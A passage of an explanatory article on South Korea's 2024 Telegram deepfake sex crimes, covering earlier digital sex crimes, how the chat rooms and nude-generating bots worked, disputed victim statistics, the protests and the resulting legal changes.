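# South Korea's 2024 deepfake sex crimes and the Telegram chat rooms behind them

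## Digital sex crimes in South Korea before August 2024, and the country's share of deepfake victims

In August 2024, reporters and activists in South Korea exposed chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where men and boys made and shared fake sexual images of women and girls they knew, including students, teachers and soldiers. Police began a seven-month crackdown, and in September parliament made it a crime to possess or view such images.

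A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording of a real person that AI has fabricated or altered. In the South Korean debate, the word usually means a sexual one made without the person's consent. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) traces the name, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", to a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities stitched in in late 2017. South Koreans class sexual deepfakes as digital sex crimes, a term covering sexual offences committed with cameras or online, from secret filming to blackmail.

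Telegram users can pass such material around in groups, where members post, or channels, where the owner posts to subscribers. They can also use bots, which are automated accounts that answer requests. Some of the bots at issue in 2024 took a photo of a clothed woman and sent back a fake nude a few seconds later.

### From Soranet to the Nth Room

*My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang et al., 2026) begins its history of these crimes in the late 1990s, when videotapes circulated first among schoolmates and then in shops. In a notorious 1997 case, high school students filmed themselves sexually assaulting a middle school girl. The authorities arrested her too, and she received probation for creating obscene material. The idea that a woman in such footage shares the blame for it persisted, and blackmailers came to rely on it.

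Soranet, an adult website that ran for 17 years and drew more than a million users, gave full access only to "creators", a status men earned by uploading voyeuristic pictures, often secret footage of women. More extreme uploads earned a higher rank. Members also posted intimate pictures of former partners and acquaintances, often with details that identified them. The media regulator, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, tried more than 200 times to block the site, but its servers were abroad, and each time the administrators moved to a new web address and announced it on Twitter. Soranet closed in June 2016, after a campaign by feminist activists.

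Secret filming, *molka* in Korean, continued without it. Police often told women who reported it that the culprits were too hard to trace. When the victims were men, officers took the cases more seriously and found the culprits faster. In 2018, women angry at this difference held the first of a series of street protests. A police investigation that year showed how profitable the trade was. According to Cha and colleagues, the file-storage companies that hosted the footage often had the same owners as the firms that victims paid to remove it, so the owners made money from both. Prosecutors linked one central figure to about 3.88 million illegal videos and profits of about 35 billion won (roughly 25 million US dollars).

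In the Nth Room case, which ran from 2018 to 2020, the abuse moved to Telegram and relied on coercion. Moon Hyung-wook, who called himself God God, created the eight numbered groups that gave the case its name. He looked for women and girls who posted revealing pictures on social media, and he and an accomplice hacked their accounts or posed as police officers. The two men then threatened to expose the victims to family, friends or employers unless they made sexual videos, and used each new video to blackmail them further. Many victims were afraid to go to the police because they expected to be treated as offenders themselves, an understandable fear given the 1997 case.

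Cho Ju-bin, known as Baksa ("Doctor"), copied the method and expanded the business. He found women through offers of part-time work or paid "sponsorship", collected their pictures and personal details, and used these to force them to send more. Free rooms carried samples and advertised the paid ones, where entry typically cost about 20,000 won (13 dollars) in prepaid gift certificates. Cho also took cryptocurrency. His "Doctor's Room" had around 15,000 members, most of whom watched but never coerced anyone themselves.

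Two university students working under the name Team Flame began documenting the rooms in July 2019, months before most of the country had heard of them. There were at least 103 confirmed victims, including 26 minors. Cho received a 40-year prison sentence in November 2020, later increased to 42 years, and Moon received 34 years in April 2021. Parliament tightened several laws in 2020 and created South Korea's first specific offence of making or distributing sexual deepfakes.

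### What an ordinary photo made possible

Making a deepfake requires only a photo of the victim's face, such as the profile picture in a messaging app. Cha and colleagues see this as a break with earlier abuse, in which perpetrators had to make physical or digital contact with the victim. That contrast fits blackmail, which depends on the victim replying, but it fits hidden-camera crimes less well. A man who sells footage from a changing room has no dealings with the woman filmed, although somebody had to bring the camera in. In a case that came to light in 2015, a man paid a woman about two million won to film in the showers of water parks. Deepfakes require no such access, and they remove any protection a woman might have had from never taking or sending an intimate picture.

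Before generative AI, men had for years pasted the faces of women they knew onto pornography by hand and posted the results with the women's names, schools or workplaces. Koreans call this practice acquaintance humiliation. Generative AI removed the need for skill and patience, and customers could easily become producers. In a case reported in 2021, a middle school student first paid someone online for a fake sexual image of two 15-year-old girls, then learned the technique, made 177 such images and sold them through Telegram.

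Unlike the victims of the Nth Room blackmailers, who knew what was happening to them, a woman whose picture someone has given to a bot may never find out. She also cannot tell whether the system has stored the picture or used it again. This is part of the cruelty, and it also makes victims very hard to count. Newspapers largely overlooked that difficulty when they reported a figure in the last days of August 2024.

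### Where the 53% comes from

Home Security Heroes' *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023) is the source of the 53% figure, which readers commonly took to mean that South Koreans are about half of the world's victims of deepfake pornography. Most Korean coverage calls the company Security Hero and describes it as a US cybersecurity firm. Euronews (2023) described it more modestly as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud, a business that presumably benefits from public alarm about stolen faces.

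Its analysts examined 95,820 deepfake videos in July and August 2023. The videos came from the top ten deepfake pornography websites and from 85 deepfake channels on platforms such as YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, according to The Star's *Rising tide of deepfake pornography targets K-pop stars* (2024). The Korea Times' *South Korea most targeted by deepfake crimes worldwide* (2024) gives the fullest account of the results. Of the people depicted in the pornography, 53% were South Korean, 20% American, 10% Japanese and 6% British. Women appeared in 99% of the videos. Eight of the ten most depicted people were South Korean singers, and the other two were also singers or actresses. The most depicted woman appeared in 1,595 videos.

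Some of these numbers seem inconsistent. The Korea Times also gives the report's yearly totals for deepfake pornography, 3,725 in 2022 and 21,019 in 2023. Subtracting both from 95,820 leaves about 71,000 videos for earlier years, when output was supposedly lower. Perhaps the yearly totals cover fewer sites.

The larger difficulty is that the percentage covers only people whom analysts could identify in videos on public sites. In the wording that The Star quotes, "South Korean singers and actresses constitute 53 per cent of the individuals featured". To assign someone a nationality, an analyst has to know who she is, which in practice means that she is famous or that the uploader has named her. The count would miss a student in Busan whose classmate posts a fake picture of her in a closed Telegram group, because the analysts did not search there and would not recognise her name. If the picture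 was a still image, it would also be excluded from a count of videos.

So the figure reflects the tastes of people who make and watch celebrity deepfakes, wherever they live, and does not measure how many Korean men commit the crime. An earlier study by the Dutch company Deeptrace offers a little evidence about where these people live. HanCinema's *K-Pop Stars Fall Victims to 'Deepfake' Porn Videos* relays a Rolling Stone report that most users of the forums where people made deepfakes came from China, a large market for Korean pop music. That account is second-hand, and Deeptrace named web users in both China and South Korea as significant makers and users of such tools.

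### How the figure changed in the retelling

Other sources dropped most of these distinctions when they repeated the figure. According to Daum's *Koreans most targeted for deepfake pornography worldwide*, about half of the world's deepfake pornography victims are Korean. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025) says South Korean women appear in more than half of all deepfake pornographic videos online and includes students and minors among them, though the company was referring to singers and actresses. Even Cha and colleagues, who know the subject well, repeat that more than half of the female victims are South Korean.

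Asia Times may have made a smaller error in reporting that 53% of the 95,820 videos featured South Korean singers and actresses. Security Hero's own wording gives a share of people, which can be very different from a share of videos. If a site holds 1,595 videos of one Korean singer and a single video each of nine American women, Koreans are 10% of the people and more than 99% of the videos. Security Hero may have counted a singer again each time she appeared, though nobody who quotes the figure seems to have asked. If it did, the outlets that wrote "videos" were closer to the truth than the company's own wording.

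### Other counts

Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. It reported that 41% of the subjects on the five leading deepfake pornography sites were American, 25% South Korean and 12% British. All were women, and 99% worked in entertainment. Three of the ten most targeted were South Korean musicians. The 25% can't be compared directly with the later study's 53%, because Deeptrace sampled five sites and drew its sources entirely from the English-speaking internet, while the later study sampled ten sites and 85 channels. The Korean share may still have risen, given how popular Korean pop music became in those years.

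Within months of Security Hero's count, *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace (2024)* showed how much the results depend on the choice of site. MrDeepFakes was then the largest open site for celebrity deepfakes. In November 2023 it held 42,986 videos, nearly half as many as Security Hero's whole sample. The researchers used news stories, celebrity websites and social media profiles to look up the 1,942 people depicted most often, who accounted for over 95% of the videos. Just over a third were American, and Koreans came second with 11%.

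In the same data, the Korean share depends on what is counted. Koreans made up 11% of those people, but uploaders had filed about 7,600 videos under "Korean", nearly 18% of the site's videos, and those videos had drawn only about 9% of all views. All three shares are well below half. The most likely explanation for the gap between them and Security Hero's figure is that some of its other sources specialised in Korean stars.

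This count also included a few people who were not famous. The site's rules allowed only celebrities with a large online following, but 271 of the 1,942 fell far below that threshold, and the researchers found no online presence for 29 of them. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because they had looked up only the half who were depicted most often.

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied the add-on files that teach an image generator to imitate a particular person. On one large sharing platform, they identified 8,243 people whom such files could reproduce, most of them associated with the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. The count is only weak evidence about sexual images, because these files can produce any sort of picture. The language models that sorted the names could also recognise only people with a public record.

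Surveys of ordinary people avoid the skew caused by famous victims. In May and June 2023, Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling firm YouGov. Overall, 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them. The rate in South Korea was 3.1%, about 1.4 times the overall rate, compared with 3.7% in Australia and 2.9% in Mexico. Each country had about 1,600 respondents, so 3.1% is only about fifty people, and the order of these three countries means very little.

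*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) combined every kind of abuse covered by the same survey, including secret filming, altered images, theft and threats. South Korea's overall rate, 18.8%, was well below those of the United States (24.2%) and Mexico (29.8%). But South Korea was the only one of the ten countries where women reported significantly more abuse than men (24.0% against 13.6%). This gap is a much better measure of what is peculiar to South Korea than the 53% figure.

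The survey also could not count women who did not know that an image of them existed. It covered only adults, and only what had happened to them since they turned 18. South Korean police found that about 60% of the country's deepfake pornography victims were teenagers, a figure Daum printed next to Security Hero's.

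## How the Telegram rooms worked and whom they targeted

Some of the rooms that came to light in 2024 were private circles that men joined by invitation, others admitted anyone who found the link, and in the largest, subscribers dealt only with a bot. Gong (2024) reported in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that by early September the targets also included journalists.

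### Seoul National University

In the summer of 2021, a 27-year-old student who uses the pseudonym Ruma began receiving a stream of messages on her phone. Someone had taken pictures of her face from social media, edited them onto naked bodies and shared them with dozens of people in a Telegram room. According to CNN, the anonymous sender mocked her, threatened to spread the images further and said the police would never find him. Officers told her they would ask Telegram for his details, but warned that the company was notorious for withholding such information.

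Police had already dropped other students' complaints after a few months because they could not identify a suspect. Ruma and several fellow students turned to Won Eun-ji, one of the two women of Team Flame, which had documented the Nth Room. Won joined the room posing as a man in his thirties and spent about two years gaining the operator's trust. Cho Jung-woo and Choi Seo-in report in *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes* (2024) that she arranged to meet him in southern Seoul on 3 April 2024, where police arrested him. When officers confronted him, Won sent him a Telegram message, and his phone pinged.

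The broadcaster MBC made the case public on 20 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed*. The operator, Park, was a Seoul National University graduate aged about 40. His main accomplice, Kang, was a 31-year-old graduate of its law school. The two had met online. According to the newspaper, Kang passed on fake images and the victims' personal details, and Park distributed them and messaged the women. They praised each other as "synthesis experts".

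Park made about 100 fakes and distributed about 1,700 through more than 20 group chats, sending links to selected people. An earlier article, *Seoul National University Version of 'n번방' Spreads to Law School*, reported about 200 chats, some with up to 50 members, but later coverage repeats the lower figure. Police confirmed 61 victims, some of them minors. Only 12 were from the university the case is named after.

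Park and Kang both blamed academic stress and attention deficit disorder. The judges did not believe them, because their messages showed careful efforts to avoid detection. According to The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years* (2024), the court found that the motive was resentment of successful women and that Telegram's anonymity made the crimes easier. Park had repeatedly failed civil service exams, and Kang had failed the bar exam.

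In October 2024 the court gave Park the full ten years prosecutors had requested, which the victims' lawyer called unusual. On 18 April 2025 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence to nine years and Kang's from four years to three and a half. The judges gave Park credit for settlements with some of the victims, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Seoul National University Nth Room' Main Perpetrator's Sentence Reduced to 9 Years*. A month earlier another accomplice, also surnamed Park, had his sentence reduced from five years to four and a half on similar grounds.

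New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* summarises Ruma's public statement about the effects on her. She became suicidal, and she still had post-traumatic stress disorder when the case came to trial three years later. She found it especially hard to bear that she had sat in the same lecture halls as the men. Until the arrests, the victims could not tell which of the men around them was responsible, and the trial court noted that many lost their trust in men altogether. Victims did not always know the men well. A 30-year-old victim told AP, in *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, that she had no meaningful memory of the two men from her university.

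### Inha University

The room targeting students of Inha University in Incheon, west of Seoul, was much bigger, with about 1,200 members, and had reportedly been running since 2020. Yoon (2024), in *Police probe online sex crime at Incheon university*, reports at least 30 victims among current and former students. Police had confirmed only four when the story broke in August 2024. *Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students* mentions 20 victims from a single student club.

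Members shared victims' phone numbers and student ID numbers along with the pictures, and voted on whom to target next. One woman said in The Asia Business Daily's *1,000 University Students Shared 'Deepfake Videos' in Chat Room for 4 Years* that she received dozens of calls and messages a day, and abuse if she did not pick up. Some members posted fake voice recordings in which victims appeared to call themselves slaves.

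A graduate learned of the room in late 2023, when strangers began writing to ask whether she was the woman in it. She complained to the police, who could not identify the operators. She then entered the room and collected evidence for the police, as The Asia Business Daily's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate* recounts.

One of the men who contacted her was sentenced to a year in prison. Over about a month, he had sent fake images to her acquaintances eight times, called or texted her ten times, and boasted in the group about being in touch with her. He said in his defence that he had wanted to warn her about the room. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake' Synthetic Photo Distribution and Stalking, 1-Year Prison Sentence in Second Trial* reports that the appeal court upheld the sentence.

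The operator was a 24-year-old graduate student, if The Asia Business Daily's *15 Arrested for Distributing Synthetic Nude Photos of University Alumni* is about the same room. The article does not name the university, but the Incheon police unit and the earlier one-year sentence both match. The student had attended the same university as the victims before moving to another for his graduate degree. He set up the group, advertised the link and gave administrator rights to the most active members. He also encouraged others to share the images in more rooms, and he kept a reserve room in case Telegram closed the first.

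Police identified 15 suspects, a little over 1% of the reported membership. The share was this small partly because, at the time, just viewing the images was not a crime if the victim was an adult.

### Rooms for schools and regions

Reports about the two universities made Ko Narin, a reporter at the Hankyoreh newspaper, suspect there were more such rooms. She searched social media and found dozens. Her article, published in the third week of August, set off the national scandal. New requests came in every minute, Ko says in *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024), a BBC report reprinted by the Kenyan newspaper The Star.

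Some groups were dedicated to a particular high school or middle school, and a girl who appeared in many images might be given a separate room. Ko was most horrified by a group dedicated to the pupils of one school, all minors, which had more than 2,000 members. Few schools have that many pupils, so many of the members must have come from elsewhere.

Other groups were organised by region, and Korean users called them rooms for overlapping acquaintances. A member posted a woman's personal details in the room for his area to see whether anyone else knew her. If somebody did, they made fakes from the pictures on her social media accounts and traded them, so the fakes reached people who could recognise her. The fakes then went on to the acquaintance humiliation rooms.

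The Asia Business Daily's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* counted 8,397 members in ten regional rooms, and about 20,000 when it included a nationwide room and the university rooms. A separate room, which existed only to share links to the others, had nearly 8,000 members just before it closed. Its size suggests that many men belonged to several rooms at once and were counted more than once in the total. But the paper could not count the dozens of smaller rooms for individual schools and neighbourhoods, most of which had shut by the time anyone looked.

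Little is known about who ran these rooms. One exception is a man in his twenties whom Seoul police arrested that August. He ran a channel called "Acquaintance Humiliation Room," and police alleged that he made and distributed 279 fake videos between May and July.

### The soldiers' room

A group active from 8 August 2024 targeted women in the armed forces. Army Technology, citing Hankyoreh, reports 850 members and at least 30 victims from the army, navy and air force. Lee Hae-rin (2024) reports over 900 members in *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes*. The group may have grown between the two counts. Members called the women "munitions" and used the term "tribute form" for a request to have a victim's photos faked.

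Members supplied each woman's name, age, rank, phone number and Instagram account, with pictures of her in uniform. According to Army Technology, only officers and non-commissioned officers could look up this information on the military intranet, which suggests that some members were serving personnel. The defence authorities hid all ID photos on the intranet as a precaution, although an official said it was not known whether anyone had used them for deepfakes.

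Administrators put applicants through several checks. According to Cha and colleagues, a man had to submit his military service record and then prove that he had sent a sexually harassing message to a female soldier whom the administrators had picked. The record alone was weak evidence of a current military post, because most South Korean men do military service.

### The bot channel

On 21 August 2024, Hankyoreh reporters followed a link on X to a Telegram channel with about 227,000 users. They gave its bot an AI-generated picture of a woman, and it produced a fake nude within five seconds. Their article, reposted online as *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn*, explains how the channel made money.

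The first two images were free. After that, each one cost a "diamond", a token priced at 49 US cents (about 650 won), and customers had to buy at least ten diamonds at a time. Users earned free diamonds by inviting friends. The operators accepted only cryptocurrency, presumably because it made them harder to trace. Users could not write to one another, and nobody could tell what they did with the pictures.

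There were many similar bots. Kim Seo-won and Cho Jung-woo's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn* (2024) describes one that took 30 seconds and charged 49 cents an image, with a minimum payment of $4.90. That minimum is exactly the price of ten diamonds, so the same people may have run both bots, or one may have copied the other. Some bots made users subscribe to related channels first, and others paid users who recruited new ones.

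Other reports give higher prices. Won Eun-ji said credits were worth about 2,650 won each and a video cost five, or about 13,260 won (ten dollars). Cha and colleagues give roughly 2,000 won for an image and 13,000 won for a video. They convert the 2,000 won to 12 dollars, but it is about $1.50 at the rate they use for the video, which they price at ten dollars. A fake nude therefore cost between fifty cents and a dollar fifty, which a teenager could easily afford.

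In Woo (2024), *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise*, Won explains that many teenagers without money earned credits by advertising the rooms or posting fakes in other chats. Telegram's revenue sharing may have given owners another incentive to attract subscribers. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, said that Telegram gives half of the advertising revenue to the owners of channels with more than 1,000 subscribers. An owner who attracts subscribers with free images could thus earn money from people who never buy anything.

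### What the 227,000 counts

Many people in South Korea assumed the 227,000 users were Korean offenders. One X user compared the number with the country's roughly 260,000 taxis and concluded that Koreans were almost as likely to come across a sex criminal as a taxi.

Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small Reform New Party, objected to this reading in a parliamentary committee on 28 August. He said foreign developers had created the channel and the figure covered users worldwide, so reports relying on it overestimated the threat. He worried that the government would respond with excessive regulation, and mentioned a student in Gwangju whom police had investigated as soon as someone reported him.

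Park Ji-hyun, the other half of Team Flame and a former interim leader of the opposition Democratic Party, replied the same day that Lee Jun-seok lacked basic common sense. In her reply, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jun-seok "Deepfake Sexual Crimes Not That Serious... Worried About Overregulation"*, she asked how anyone was supposed to protect victims and find perpetrators if even a temporary block on Telegram counted as excessive while the company refused to cooperate. She did not dispute his point about the number, but told his party not to obscure the issue by arguing about how many people were involved.

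Lee Jun-seok was right about the figure. Hankyoreh had itself reported that the channel probably had members of many nationalities. South Korea had about 3.16 million active Telegram users in July 2023, so if every subscriber had been Korean, about one in fourteen of the country's users would have belonged to the channel. Subscribing also does not show that a person made an image. Some subscribers will have joined only out of curiosity, and others may have made hundreds of images.

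But his conclusion about the threat does not follow from how many foreigners used a bot. The evidence for the threat came mainly from the school, regional and university rooms, which had thousands of members even by a cautious count. The victims in those rooms were Korean, and members often knew them personally.

### Entry, shared guilt and the division of labour

To get into many of the rooms, a man had to supply material about a victim. One set of rules that the BBC saw required more than four photos of a person, with her name, age and area. Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026), whose reporter went into some rooms undercover, says the applicant also had to make up a degrading sexual story about the woman.

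A rule like this supplies the room with new material and makes it harder for police officers and journalists to join, since they can hardly submit material about a real woman. It also implicates every member, which Cha and colleagues argue made members feel safe, even though the documents they had submitted could have been used against them. They compare the process to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

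The explanation fits the soldiers' room best. It fits the Inha room less well, because the operator advertised an open link. It does not fit the bot channel at all, because people joined it for the free images without having to give anything up.

Members of the group chats divided the work. Some supplied photos and personal details, some made the fakes, and some contacted the victims, while administrators decided who could stay. A member needed no technical skill to take part, and he could tell himself that others were responsible for the worst of it. According to Truthdig, the harassment sometimes turned into blackmail of the kind used in the Nth Room case.

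The bots let customers make their own fakes. Won said that customers who paid for a fake also gained access to rooms with images of many other women, where they could presumably trade what they had made. Any buyer could therefore become a supplier, like the middle school student in the 2021 case.

### How many victims came forward

South Korea's national victim support centre helped 1,807 victims of deepfakes and other altered images in 2024, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a report on Gyeonggi Province's response to the crimes. Of these victims, 1,754 were female. By age, 839 were teenagers or younger and 829 were in their twenties.

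By 6 September, the education ministry's own count for schools had reached 617 victims that year, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers. By early November, more than 900 pupils, teachers and other staff had reported harm, excluding universities. One teacher, whom CNN calls Kim, had learned she was a victim in July 2023, when a student showed her pictures of herself on Twitter. She and a colleague expected the official route to take too long, so they tracked down the person responsible themselves and found it was a quiet student neither would have suspected.

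These totals can't be added together, since a pupil may have both told her school and gone to the support centre. They also leave out anyone who never found out or never came forward. The man in his twenties whom Seoul police arrested in August allegedly victimised as many as 246 people in less than three months. If one operator could harm that many, 1,807 people in a year is probably a small part of the total.

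## The protests and the September 2024 law on possession and viewing

In the last days of August 2024, social media users shared lists of schools whose pupils supposedly appeared in the Telegram rooms. An online map built from users' tips marked the schools across the country. The entries were unconfirmed, so a girl who found her school on the map could not tell whether the room contained any pictures or whether she was in them.

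Official counts rose more slowly. The education ministry had received 196 reports when *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (The Korea Times, 2024) described women rushing to delete photos from their accounts. By 6 September, the ministry had received 434 reports and referred 350 of them to the police, according to Baek and Park. In a ministry survey published that December, 85.9% of girls and 63.1% of boys said the crimes in schools had made them anxious.

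Some schools told girls to delete their photos. In a published speech from a rally on 6 September 2024, teacher Ji Hye-bok complained that schools had gathered girls and warned them to be careful. Kim Yeo-jin, head of the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, asked who the internet was for if all women could do was log out and take down their pictures. Deleting photos also offered limited protection, since a classmate could easily take new ones.

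### The protests

A photograph published with Gong's report shows protesters in Seoul on 30 August wearing eye masks and holding posters that called the state an accomplice in the repeated crimes. A much larger rally followed on 21 September near Hyehwa Station, where women had protested against secret filming in 2018. The Korea Times' *Thousands rally in Seoul for stronger action against deepfake crimes* (2024) put the crowd at more than 6,000, and The Diplomat's *South Korean Women Have Another Digital Sex Crime to Worry About* (2024) put it at 6,000. The organisers estimated 5,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Participants Must Be Punished*. Organisers usually give the higher number, so theirs may have been an early count.

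Students from six women's universities in the Seoul area had formed the group behind the rally after a man in Jinju attacked a convenience store worker in November 2023 because she had short hair. Their slogan was "Punish all who made it, sold it, and watched it". They accused the courts of letting offenders off lightly and the police of leaving victims to track down the culprits themselves, as Ruma and the teacher Kim had ended up doing. They also wanted parliament to regulate AI companies. *Women's movement to denounce deepfake sex crimes in Korea spreads around the world* (Lee Yae-seul, 2024) describes protests supporting them abroad, including in London and Tokyo.

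Much of the anger was directed at President Yoon Suk Yeol. He had told the authorities to "thoroughly investigate and eradicate" digital sex crimes, but he had also campaigned on abolishing the gender equality ministry, which had no minister at the time. Kim Yeo-jin said on 6 September that Yoon's government denied the existence of structural sexism and had cut 14.2 billion won (about 10.6 million dollars) from budgets for preventing violence against women and supporting victims. The neglect predated Yoon. The organisers at Hyehwa complained that the state had failed to solve the problem since the 2018 protests, which took place under his predecessor. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea's Digital Sex Crime Deepfake Crisis* (2024) also notes that the country's leaders had struggled for years to understand how much harm these crimes cause.

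### The argument over misogyny

Kim Yeo-jin objected to officials who described deepfakes as a safety problem that could affect anyone, or as the work of a few monsters. In her view, both left out the cause, men's power over women. Kim Chan-seo, a young man who had attended a boys' high school, told the same rally that the news had first struck him as familiar. His classmates used to pass around Instagram photos of teachers, celebrities and girls from other schools, and rate their looks. He would not have been very surprised to learn that one of them had taken part in the rooms.

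In *Mobilising Digital Feminism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bartolozzi, Corsaro and Van Nguyen (2025) study how campaigners used social media between August and November 2024 and describe a movement that condemned pervasive misogyny in Korean society. They selected posts by hashtag and keyword, so the study documents the campaigners' views but can't show how many other people shared them.

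Others rejected this explanation or doubted that there was much of a problem. Kang Na-yeon, a student organiser, said that some people at universities had called the harm exaggerated before they knew how serious it was. They also told women who spoke out that nobody would bother to make a deepfake of them. Some men resented being treated as potential criminals. A student at Hyehwa responded that women had to worry about deepfakes every time they did a group assignment with male classmates, and that people should blame the society that had made women suspicious.

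Almost all the victims who sought help were female, so it is hard to treat deepfake sex crimes as a problem that affects everyone equally. The judges in the Seoul National University case found resentment of successful women, but we can't assume that every 15-year-old who tried a bot felt the same. Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* reports that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo spoke of crimes committed "in the name of curiosity" when the Cabinet approved the new law. Curiosity may explain why a boy tries a bot once, but it doesn't explain why men sent the deepfakes to the victim or voted on whom to target next.

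### The 2020 offence and what it left out

Before 2020, prosecutors had to rely on laws written for other purposes. In 2018, a student at Hanyang University in Seoul lost his phone, which turned out to contain sexual composites of about 20 women he knew. He had ordered the pictures from a Twitter account, supplying the women's photos and personal details. The university expelled him, but after several years of trials the courts acquitted him. In a statement that an activist read out on 6 September, one of the victims said he was acquitted because a computer file did not count as an "obscene object" under the Criminal Act.

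Parliament added Article 14-2 to the Sexual Violence Punishment Act in March 2020, creating a specific offence that took effect that June. Jeon Su-yeon (2024), a public-interest lawyer, described its text and gaps in a paper for an emergency forum of Korean churches. Article 14-2 covered anyone who edited, synthesised or processed a picture, video or sound recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse "sexual desire or shame". It did not require the use of AI. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (37,500 dollars), rising to seven years for distributing such material online for profit.

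However, making a false image was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, so a man who made fakes of a colleague to keep for himself committed no offence. Buying fakes was not an offence either, and a buyer who planned to pass them on committed no offence until he tried to do so. Jeon thought the article also did not cover showing a friend a fake on one's phone, because this was neither "providing" the image nor displaying it publicly.

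Since May 2020, anyone who possessed or watched secretly filmed sexual material had faced up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (22,500 dollars). Lawmakers proposed extending this rule to deepfakes twice in 2021, but neither bill passed. In September 2024 they introduced more than 20 bills to amend the Act, most of which overlapped with earlier bills that had lapsed.

### What parliament passed

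The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. It took effect on 16 October. The table compares the old and amended versions of Article 14-2 with the separate law on sexual material involving minors.

| Act | Article 14-2 before 16 October 2024 | Article 14-2 since then | Law on minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years, if intended for distribution | Up to 7 years, whatever the intent | Life, or at least 5 years |
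| Distributing, other than for profit | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Buying, possessing or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years or a fine of 30 million won | At least 1 year |

In the table, only the penalties under the law on minors are minimums. Three years is the maximum prison term for possession under Article 14-2, and a judge can impose a fine instead. Daum News' *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation* (2024) wrongly gives three years as the minimum.

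Reports also disagree about whether the word "knowingly" stayed in the bill. The legislation committee added it the day before the vote to protect people who had stored or viewed a fake without realising what it was, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment*. Before the vote, the opposition proposed an amendment deleting the word, and the Assembly agreed, as The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reports. Several English-language articles on the final vote still describe the bill as if it contained the word, including Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024).

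People almost certainly cannot go to prison for viewing something they did not know was a deepfake, although the newspaper concluded that they could. South Korean criminal law generally requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise, and the 2020 rule on secretly filmed material does not include the word "knowingly" either. Some lawmakers had opposed the word because it clashed with the terminology of existing law. In 2026 the Supreme Court said the new offence begins when a person starts to possess a false image knowing that it is false. Deleting "knowingly" therefore seems to have changed very little, though it left readers with opposite ideas of what parliament had done.

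Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese organisation that sent a team to Seoul to study the system, concludes that South Korea has criminalised every stage of digital sexual violence, from filming and altering to viewing and threats. Baek and Park point to cases that Article 14-2 still does not cover. One is a post pairing a woman's ordinary photo and personal details with a sex video of someone else, so that viewers assume she is in it. They also doubt that the article covers AI-generated images of a recognisable person made without an original picture. This gap could become important as image generators improve.

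### When the victim is a minor

The Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offences already punished possession and viewing. The main new offence parliament added in September was using sexually exploitative material to blackmail or coerce a minor. Blackmail now carries a minimum of three years in prison and coercion five, compared with minimums of one and three years under the general law.

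In case 2024Do17801, decided on 14 August 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that a fake nude of a minor, such as a 15-year-old, often does not fall under this stricter law. The defendant had put a minor's face on the body of an unknown woman, and had made a second image by photographing a picture of the same victim with a sexual addition. Prosecutors charged this as producing child sexual exploitation material.

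The statute defines such material as showing either a real child taking part in sexual activity or a person or representation "clearly recognisable" as a child doing so. The judges ruled that a composite or deepfake can never meet the first definition, even with a real child's face, because the image it shows is created. It can meet the second if it depicts sexual activity. Courts must then consider all the circumstances, including the figure's apparent age and physical development, the victim's real age and identity, how the image was made and its setting.

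The court agreed with the lower court that neither of the defendant's images qualified as child sexual exploitation material. It dismissed the prosecutors' appeal and left in place a conviction under Article 14-2. Producing child sexual exploitation material carries a minimum of five years in prison, whereas the maximum under Article 14-2 for making a false image was then five years.

In a case that Herald Business reported in 2026, a man in his twenties had paid 20,000 won (13 dollars) for composites of underage female celebrities. The Cheonan branch of the Daejeon District Court acquitted him of possessing child sexual exploitation material, partly because the pictures were only fabrications using the victims' faces. The court added that being in an idol group does not make it common knowledge that a singer is under 19. If the judges meant that no composite could ever count as such material,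 they went further than they needed to, since the Supreme Court had expressly left that possibility open.

The 2024 amendment therefore also matters for minors. Article 14-2 has no age limit, so prosecutors can use it against someone who keeps a fake of a child that falls outside the stricter law. Before 16 October 2024, no possession offence covered such fakes.

### 195 images on an old phone

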